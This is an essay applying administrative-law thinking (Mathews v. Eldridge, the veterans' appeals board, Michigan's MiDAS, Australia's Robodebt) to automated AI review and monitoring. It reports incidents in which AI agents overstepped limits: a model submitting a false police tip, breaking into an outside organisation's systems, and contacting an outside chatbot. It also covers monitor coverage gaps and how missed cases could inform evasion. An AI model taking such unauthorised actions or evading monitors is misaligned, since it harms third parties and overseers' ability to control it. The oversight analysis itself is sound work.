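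Mashaw developed this argument in his book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), a study of the same disability programme. He distinguished three ideas of what makes such a system just. The first judges it by how accurately and cheaply it carries out the programme's rules, the second by how well it serves claimants, as a professional serves clients, and the third by how fairly it hears competing claims, as a trial does. He thought the first deserved more respect than lawyers gave it. Clear instructions, training and checks on samples of decisions affect every claimant, while a hearing helps only those who ask for one.

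Suppose an unclear instruction causes errors in 1% of a million decisions, and 5% of the people affected appeal successfully. Appeals correct 500 of the 10,000 errors. Rewriting the instruction would prevent nearly all such errors the following year.

The outcome of a hearing also depends on who holds it. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared American officials' asylum decisions, including about 140,000 by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. The study can't show which judge was right, but they can't both have applied the law correctly to similar groups of applicants.

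A company can avoid most of this variation by giving every case to the same model with the same instructions. Some randomness remains, as when the reviewers of software patches gave different estimates for identical prompts. The greater danger is that a single mistaken interpretation, such as an unusually harsh one, then affects every user until someone rewrites the instructions, whereas a harsh judge affects only the people who come before that judge. The error may also be harder to notice, because there are no decisions from a more lenient reviewer to compare it with.

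### Why the veterans' quality programme failed

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides appeals from veterans whom the government has refused benefits, checked samples of its decisions for such errors for nearly 15 years, with little apparent benefit. Staff attorneys reviewed a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they sent the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it. The programme was meant to measure accuracy and reduce the number of decisions that a higher court sent back.

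*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare decisions that had gone through quality review with decisions that hadn't. The Board of Veterans' Appeals had picked drafts for review at random, so the comparison could be treated as an experiment. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed or returned the decision.

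The programme's two aims conflicted. Each error the reviewers recorded lowered the Board's published accuracy rate, so the Board had a reason to define errors narrowly. It reported 94% accuracy, although the court found fault with most of the decisions veterans appealed. Those appeals were not a random sample, but Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design.

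The reviewers also could not change much. If they read 5–10% of all drafts and found errors in 6% of those, they sent back between 0.3% and 0.6% of the Board's output. But if judges wrote better decisions in general because any draft might be checked, the reviewed and unreviewed cases would have improved together, and the comparison would miss that benefit.

David Ames, a co-author who had worked at the Board, told Medical Xpress (2019) that talented attorneys had been producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". Ho and Marcus add in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the programme gave the Board no incentive to improve and Congress no meaningful measure of its work. The same researchers studied quality assurance at three agencies for *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* and found that officials had never settled what it was for.

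The Board later changed its process. According to GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Board checks a random sample of drafts each month and tracks what happens to its decisions in court. But it had not fully assessed why its common errors occurred.

An AI company could easily repeat the older mistake if it judges its monitoring team by the share of verdicts that survive an internal check, because the team can improve its score by making the check less strict. The company needs at least one measure that the team doesn't control, such as how often users had to undo approved actions or what an outside reviewer finds in the same sample of verdicts.

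### Reviewing the system or the case

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar, applies the lessons of mass adjudication to social media. *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (Douek, 2022) argues that regulators wrongly picture moderation as a series of small trials over individual posts, so they try to make platforms accountable by giving users more procedural rights in each case. The decisions that matter most come earlier, when a platform writes its rules, designs its software and chooses which errors to tolerate. Douek wants the law to regulate those decisions directly, for example by requiring platforms to publish moderation plans and to separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth.

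The argument fits automated review of agents even better. Whoever sets up a sandbox decides which actions run without any review, and in OpenAI's snapshot more than nine in ten actions did. No one appealing an individual case would challenge that decision.

Kate Klonick, who also studies how platforms govern speech, was less convinced. In a reply quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), she objects that it isn't enough "to just generally describe some things as 'systemic'" and others as not. Individual complaints are part of the system too, and sometimes people learn only from them that it has gone wrong.

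Averages can also hide serious wrongs to particular people. Suppose a reviewer wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests overall, which looks acceptable. If 2% of those requests are in a language it handles badly, and it wrongly blocks 10% of them, users of that language are wrongly blocked at more than 30 times the rate of everyone else, which is about 0.3%. Breaking the figures down by language would reveal this, but someone has to think of doing it, and a complaint from one of those users might prompt them. The Supreme Court accepted this weakness in Eldridge's case when it said that procedure should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

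A system-level check can reduce the number of people who need an individual remedy, but it can't replace that remedy when a person has lost something the company can give back. For blocked commands, where the agent usually finds another way within a minute, the system-level check is probably enough.

### One set of safeguards for every use of AI

If procedure should vary with the stakes, a law that requires the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI will require too much for some uses. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about unemployment benefits, citing *Mathews*. Agencies can use AI to turn scanned forms into text, find documents, check drafts for errors, flag claims as possible fraud, or decide claims outright. A 2023 draft federal policy would have required any system that "meaningfully" influenced a benefits decision to have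 safeguards such as impact assessments, public consultation and a way to opt out. The draft did not make clear which of these uses of AI met that standard.

Martin and colleagues think opting out best shows the problem. If many people refuse to let software check their forms for blank answers, the agency must run a second, manual process, and everybody waits longer. Delay is a serious harm in these programmes. When claims surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the share of unemployment benefits that states paid on time fell from 97% to below 60%. Human decisions, the baseline for judging software, are also often flawed. In 2022 nearly half of the denials in the federal food assistance programme were incorrect or lacked proper notice.

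The government's final policy of March 2024 addressed some of these criticisms but kept the basic structure, in which the whole set of requirements applies to any system that affects people's rights and not to others. Such a rule is easy to check, an advantage the essay gives little credit. An agency that may tailor its own safeguards can convince itself that it needs very few. The essay mentions a Michigan system that falsely accused thousands of people of fraud, and the officials who ran it presumably thought their safeguards were adequate.

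To keep this flexibility and still check it, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that courts defer to an agency's use of AI if the agency has audited the system against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. The agency would keep a file on each system's purpose, tests and versions, and a sufficiently large change to the model would require new procedure. One evaluation can cover many decisions, so the work of oversight grows more slowly than the number of cases. The rule on model changes would fit AI companies well, because replacing the model behind a reviewer is like replacing every judge in a court overnight. But the proposal relies on good audits, and the veterans' board also passed its audit at 94%.

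### Auditing what the reviewer passed

A useful audit samples the cases that a reviewer passed as well as those it flagged. Checking flagged cases reveals false alarms and correct flags that a later filter or a person dismissed, but only the passed cases can reveal what the reviewer missed. Martin and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly have people check a random sample of AI outputs, which also keeps staff skilled enough to do the work themselves.

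Random sampling works well for common errors and badly for rare ones. Suppose a reviewer passes 990,000 transcripts, and people read a random 1,000 of them and find nothing harmful. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n cases contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 harmful transcripts. To show that there are no more than 30, people would have to read about 99,000.

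An auditor can do better by reading more of the transcripts where a mistake would be serious, such as those with irreversible actions or scores just below the flagging threshold. If the auditor records each transcript's chance of being picked, the results still give an unbiased estimate for the whole set.

When harms are rare, planted test cases are a more efficient way to estimate how many the reviewer misses than random audits. Suppose a company inserts 200 invented harmful transcripts and the reviewer flags 180, or 90%. If people also confirm that 90 of the real transcripts it flagged are harmful, there were probably about 100 real harmful transcripts, and the reviewer missed about ten. A random audit of 1,000 passed transcripts would almost certainly have found none of those ten. But the estimate holds only if the invented cases are as hard to detect as the real ones, and real misconduct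 that nobody has thought of is likely to be harder to detect.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclose

Both companies test their monitoring of internal agents with planted cases, which GovAI calls synthetic attacks. As far as its researchers know, no other company has published anything about such monitoring. They conclude that outsiders still can't tell how well either system works overall.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those cases get past the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That says little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies:

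1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review;
3. report what fraction of those the human reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks they expect from a real misaligned model.

The first three fractions multiply. If a company monitors 90% of its agents' work, the pipeline sends 72% of harmful transcripts to people, and people escalate 90% of those, then 58% of harmful transcripts lead to a response. A company that published only its monitor's score, which might be 90%, would make its oversight look much more effective than it is. Anthropic's small trial with inserted transcripts measured only part of the second fraction.

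The fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow because nobody has a collection of real attacks by a scheming model to copy. A company has to imagine them, and the people who build the monitor may imagine only attacks it can catch. Asking an outside group to write some of the tests would help.

### How long detection takes

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on the Philadelphia police's page for unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched a description. The model had been practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of the instructions might therefore not have flagged what the model did.

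Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. In Philadelphia, that was partly because the police system had marked the tip as spam and police staff vet every tip before detectives follow it up.

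Other cases took much less time or much more. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, cites an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot:

| Incident | Until someone or something detected it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent contacts an outside chatbot | Within 15 minutes | A person began reviewing it 3 minutes later; the run ended 2.5 hours later |
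| Claude sends the police a false tip | 72 days | Anthropic told the police 9 days later |
| Claude gains access to an outside organisation's systems | About 7 months | Anthropic published its account in September |

In the first incident, the model flagged the problem in 15 minutes, and most of the delay came afterwards. A company that measured only the time to a flag would have overlooked the 2.5 hours. Companies should therefore time detection, human review and the final response separately.

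The break-in took place in January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company noticed only in August, while assembling material for METR, that its first scan had left out some transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says that the first scan began only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Outside events prompted both discoveries, whereas a routine audit would have been scheduled in advance. Gaps in coverage can go unnoticed even longer. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers.

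Sampling is a slow way to detect harmful behaviour. If the behaviour occurs k times a day, an audit reads a fraction f of transcripts, and the auditor recognises the problem with probability d, detection takes on average 1 / (k × f × d) days. With two cases a day, a 1% sample and a 50% chance of recognition, that is 100 days. The same audit would have a 99.5% chance of missing a single event like the false tip, so only a reviewer that reads everything can find such events promptly.

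Published detection delays also tend to look too short, because the average leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. Planted cases avoid this, since the company knows when each one began and can count those still undetected after a month.

How long a review can wait depends on how long the action can be undone. A deleted branch may be recoverable from a backup for 30 days, so finding the deletion on day 29 is far better than on day 31. If an action can't be reversed, reviewing it sooner mainly helps prevent a repeat, and the money may be better spent on review before the action.

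### Outside review with withheld evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It includes a review of that argument by Claude, which is not an independent judge because Anthropic built it. Anthropic also gave METR a fuller, private version.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public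 evidence suggested.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed only minor points after the company's comments. Their work was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Readers still can't check the most important criticism because the examples behind it are private.

METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It saw the private report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, though it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for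 automated research.

The programme in Eldridge had a similar arrangement. Claimants could not read their own medical reports, but any representative they chose could, even a friend, so the Court thought the restriction unimportant. The comparison makes the AI companies' arrangement look better than it is, because claimants chose their representatives, while the public did not choose METR and Anthropic decides what METR may see.

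Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that private verification is enough at this stage. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor's verdict therefore rests largely on judgment that outsiders can't examine, and the field can't use the private evidence to develop better standards.

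Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a monitor missed could help an attacker, or a later model that learns of it, avoid detection. But this risk justifies withholding individual examples much more than withholding totals. A company could publish four of the figures GovAI asks for (coverage, human review, escalation and delay) without releasing any transcripts.

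## When the party being judged is a person

Published error rates help outsiders assess a review system, but they do little for someone it has wrongly accused. That person needs to know the accusation and have a way to answer it. Courts provide both, partly for accuracy, since the accused often knows things nobody else does, and partly out of respect for the person. Michigan and Australia each built an automated system that accused benefit claimants without giving them adequate notice or an adequate chance to respond.

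### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to look for fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling, describes the process as the claimants who sued alleged it worked:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with those of employers and other agencies, going back six years, and flagged discrepancies. It did not check whether the employer had made the mistake.
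2. It also spread each person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter. If someone had earned anything in that quarter but reported no income for one of its weeks, the software treated this as fraud.
3. It sent a questionnaire to the person's online account. This asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits, but it didn't say what they had supposedly done.
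4. Certain answers, or no answer within ten days, led automatically to a finding of fraud.
5. The agency demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the benefits, and it could take tax refunds and wages to collect it.

The second step would wrongly flag many honest people. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in January and February and then lost her job. Her earnings average $500 a week over the quarter's 13 weeks, so she would seem to have hidden $500 in each week of March, when she truthfully reported earning nothing.

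Many of the online accounts were dormant, and the agency did not write, email or phone to say a questionnaire was waiting. Patti Jo Cahoo learned of a 2014 finding only in December 2015, when the agency refused her new claim. She later could not pay her rent and lost her home.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that a state review of some of them found it wrong 93% of the time. The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by software alone in August 2015 and later checked all the findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

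| Who made the original finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Human involvement may have prevented many errors, but the two groups may also have contained different kinds of cases. Even with an investigator, the agency reversed more than 40% of findings. Its use of averaged wages may explain why. The agency had relied on them in 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement, according to an interim count in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator who starts from a false weekly figure and has no payslips to compare it with will tend to repeat the software's mistake.

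According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, most of the people whose cases were reversed had received too much money but had not intended to commit fraud. The penalty depended on whether someone had lied or made an honest mistake, which a system that looks only for discrepancies can't determine.

Appeals corrected little of this. Only 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through an appeal. People who objected could still lose money before the agency considered their objections. Grant Bauserman protested a demand for $19,910 on time, but the agency intercepted his tax refund in June 2015 before reviewing his evidence. Three months later, it declared its findings void and returned the money.

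The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) held by four votes to three that Bauserman and others could sue the state for damages over the lack of due process. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the fully automated findings stopped.

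### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a much larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme took people's income from tax records, divided it evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported when claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If that person claimed benefits in the second half, the scheme would calculate a large overpayment.

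According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the recipient then had to provide enough information to explain the difference. If they didn't, the government declared that they owed a debt, which it could collect from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

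At an earlier stage of the case, the Federal Court of Australia said in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that officials should have seen the flaw, because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Many were also poorly placed to challenge the government. Some told the court of their shame at being called welfare cheats, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe.

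A first settlement in 2021 added A$112 million to the refunds. A royal commission then uncovered documents suggesting that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. In June 2026 the court approved a new settlement of up to A$548.5 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it.

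Individual appeals detected the fault. A tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but the government treated each decision as the end of one case and continued the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, several inquiries by oversight agencies didn't stop it either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore recommended a system for alerting senior officials to significant tribunal decisions, and a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision. It also recommended that officials normally pause collection of a debt while someone disputes it, which would have helped Bauserman too.

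### When silence counts as proof

A mismatch between two records is a good reason to ask someone a question, but MiDAS and Robodebt went wrong when they treated the lack of an answer as proof.

Suppose 10% of flags are correct, and 70% of both honest and dishonest people don't reply because the message never reaches them. Silence then carries no information, and the chance that a silent person did wrong is still 10%. If dishonest people are twice as likely to stay silent, the chance rises only to about 18%. Neither figure comes close to justifying a fraud penalty.

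An AI company could make this mistake by emailing a user about a suspected breach and permanently closing the account if the user doesn't reply within ten days. A temporary restriction might be reasonable if the danger is serious, but before making it permanent, the company should have enough evidence to support the decision without counting the user's silence.

### The right to be heard

The leading American case on hearings is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but they could get an oral hearing only afterwards. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting. Recipients were entitled to timely notice with detailed reasons, and to speak, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official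 then had to decide based on the evidence and explain the decision.

The Court reasoned that written objections were not enough because many recipients could not write effectively, and because someone who speaks in person can adapt their argument to what the official seems to think important. The MiDAS questionnaire gave people much less chance to respond. Its choices included "I needed the money" and "I did not understand how to report my earnings", but an innocent person who had earned nothing that week would have had to choose "Other". People could add a statement and evidence, but this option was hard to use without knowing the accusation.

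In 2019 the Sixth Circuit relied on *Goldberg* when it let the claimants' due process case continue. But in 2023, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, it held that two supervisors were immune from the lawsuit. By then only four plaintiffs remained, and the evidence showed that none of them had been receiving benefits when the software accused them. The agency had sent them notices with 30 days to protest and had taken their money only months or years later, and no earlier case clearly prohibited that. The court did not decide whether the agency's forms were constitutional. The trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, had found that they did not adequately tell people they were accused of fraud.

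The timing of a hearing matters as much for automated review. A person who can keep working while an appeal is pending loses far less from a wrong accusation than one whose business account is suspended immediately. When immediate action is necessary, the hearing should follow within days.

### Whether the accused must be able to understand the system

The legal scholar Danielle Citron extended these ideas to software in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She pointed out that programmers who turn a policy into code can change the policy without anyone noticing. Programmers had built more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. Citron proposed that software should keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision, that agencies should test it before and during use, and that officials who hear appeals should learn not to trust computers too readily.

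Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, argues that governments should use only AI that people can interpret. Duke Law's *How to Protect Due Process Rights in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that such a "glass box" system shows which factors it used and how much weight it gave them. Garrett cites research finding that glass-box systems perform as well as opaque ones. He also wants governments to test a system's reliability before using it. One of his examples is Francisco Arteaga, whom the police arrested for robbery after facial recognition software matched him to security footage. Arteaga spent nearly four years in jail before trial while fighting for information about that software.

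Rane (2025), in *Position*, doubts that openness can solve the problem for today's largest models, because even their developers can't fully explain why a model gave a particular answer. She warns that the explanations language models write of their own decisions can be fluent but are often false. She concludes that current AI should not make any decision to which due process applies.

Her best example of what notice requires is *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), about an Idaho budget tool that cut state aid for adults with developmental disabilities. The state had built the tool from just 733 data points and never checked whether it was reducing budgets arbitrarily. The court rejected the state's claim that the details were trade secrets. It also found the notices inadequate because people could not tell why their budgets had fallen and so could not challenge the cuts.

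Rane contrasts this with *State v. Loomis*, also from 2016, in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a secret risk score when sentencing because the score wasn't decisive. She asks why the score should be used if it has no real effect, and why it should be kept secret if it does.

MiDAS and Robodebt complicate the argument for interpretability. Both systems averaged people's salaries, which anyone could understand, yet they produced false accusations for years. Their victims needed someone to tell them the rule and let them show that it didn't fit their case. Testing would have helped even more, because an official who compared the averages with 100 people's payslips would probably have found the flaw within a week.

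When an AI reviewer reads conversations, I think the notice should concentrate on grounds that the user can check. "You broke our policy" is useless because it doesn't identify anything the user can dispute. The notice could instead say, "On 3 May you asked for help getting into this server, which our rules prohibit unless you own it," and a user who owns the server could then prove it. American law has a similar rule for agencies. Under *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave for it, not on better ones its lawyers think of later.

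This rule reduces the harm from false explanations. If a second reviewer checks the stated ground from scratch and finds it unsupported, the sanction ends, whatever caused the model's verdict. But the rule doesn't expose selective enforcement. A model might report a real breach by one user and overlook the same breach by another because the two write differently. Each notice would look fine by itself, so the company also has to compare error rates across groups.

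Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* argues that some traditional procedural rights will have to change as machines become better decision-makers. One example is the rule that officials must not apply a policy without considering individual circumstances. Human judgment risks inconsistency between similar cases, while a machine may overlook differences that matter. If human intervention makes a system's decisions worse, the essay argues, the law should focus less on who decided and more on how an agency bought, tested and documented the system. It predicts that the values behind the old rights will survive in this form but acknowledges that this is conjecture.

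Robodebt partly supports this view. Proper testing would have done more good than 433,000 separate hearings. But the averaging ignored the individual circumstances of people wrongly accused of debts, and those people brought the fault to the tribunal. Until tests are good enough to find such cases first, people still need a way to explain what is different about their circumstances.

### What governments and companies owe

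The American constitutional right to due process applies only against the government, so a private AI company that closes someone's account doesn't owe them a *Goldberg* hearing. The user may have rights under the contract, but companies write those contracts and usually give themselves broad discretion.

A company's legal position can change when it works for a state. The plaintiffs in the MiDAS case also sued two contractors that, according to the Eastern District of Michigan, played key roles in developing and implementing the system. A government therefore can't assume that buying its automated reviewer from a private firm avoids constitutional questions.

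Legislatures can also impose similar duties on companies. American lenders have to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. The European Union goes further. It gives users of online platforms appeal rights, and its General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by automation alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

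European courts have enforced these rules against companies. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud with little more than symbolic staff involvement. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that a company can't refuse to explain an automated credit decision just by citing trade secrets. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Wisconsin court could have used the same compromise for its risk score.

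Rane suggests that companies not covered by these laws use due process as a minimum checklist, partly because it would prepare them for future regulation. A company could give people notice and a chance to respond without copying a full trial, though a neutral decision-maker is harder to provide.

### How fair people think a machine is

Hearings also affect whether people accept a decision as fair. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested this for AI judges in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. In two experiments, members of the public read about legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge and rated how fair the proceedings were. The researchers varied whether the parties got a hearing and how easy the decision was to interpret.

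People rated human proceedings as fairer than AI ones overall. A hearing and a more interpretable decision each narrowed the gap, and in some circumstances people saw the AI proceeding as no less fair than the human one. People who still preferred human judges seemed to do so mostly because they believed human judges were more accurate and considered the case more thoroughly. It mattered less whether they thought the judge had understood the person or given them a chance to speak. If that is right, good evidence of accuracy could change people's minds about an AI judge.

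The type of case also seems to matter. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found that people trusted human judges more and were more willing to bring a case before them, even though they recognised that an algorithm would be quicker and cheaper. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A user may therefore accept an automated decision about spam but want a person to review a chat about self-harm.

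These participants judged imaginary cases, and someone who has lost a real account may react differently. Public opinion of AI may also have changed since 2022.

Perceived fairness can also mislead. In an experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinions before the target was set, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their opinions could no longer change the target, still rated it fairer than those who had no say did.

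This is some of the best evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake. It also means a company could make users feel better with an appeal form that nobody reads. Satisfaction surveys would not detect this, so a better test is to submit some appeals with decisive new evidence and see whether the decisions change.

### When the accused is an AI agent

Blocking an agent's command doesn't punish anyone. A mistaken block costs the user time, and sometimes the whole task, but it doesn't brand the agent a criminal or leave it without an income. Several protections that criminal law gives the accused therefore lose most of their purpose:

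- **Silence:** A criminal defendant can refuse to testify. A developer can read the agent's reasoning and question it as often as necessary.
- **Entrapment:** Courts may refuse to convict someone whom the police persuaded to commit a crime. Developers can tempt agents with staged opportunities, because the aim is to find weaknesses before they do any damage.
- **Repeated trials:** The rule against retrying an acquitted defendant would stop a developer from rerunning an agent's decision 1,000 times to learn whether an error was a fluke.

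A hearing for an agent is also optional. Its only purpose is to give the reviewer facts it can check, not to spare any feelings the agent may have about being ignored.

Safeguards that improve accuracy, such as a complete record and a reviewer independent of the agent, remain useful. Giving reasons for a decision is also still useful, because it shows the user what permission was missing.

The full set of protections applies again when a finding about an agent becomes an accusation against a person. Suppose an agent tries to break into another company's server. The reviewer can block the command without knowing whether the user asked for it, a web page hijacked the agent or the agent misunderstood its task, but whether to close the user's account depends on the cause. The company should treat the block as grounds for an investigation, then give the user notice and a chance to respond before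 deciding. The same applies to an employer who wants to discipline an employee for what the employee's agent did.

Some philosophers think that AI agents may eventually have moral claims of their own. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have morally significant interests in the near future, and that companies should start assessing this. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for the models' welfare. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has argued that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems and that companies should avoid building AI that seems conscious. Even if agents do have interests, a blocked command would probably matter little to them. Retraining or permanently deleting a model might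 matter much more, so any case for giving an AI system a hearing for its own sake would start with those decisions.
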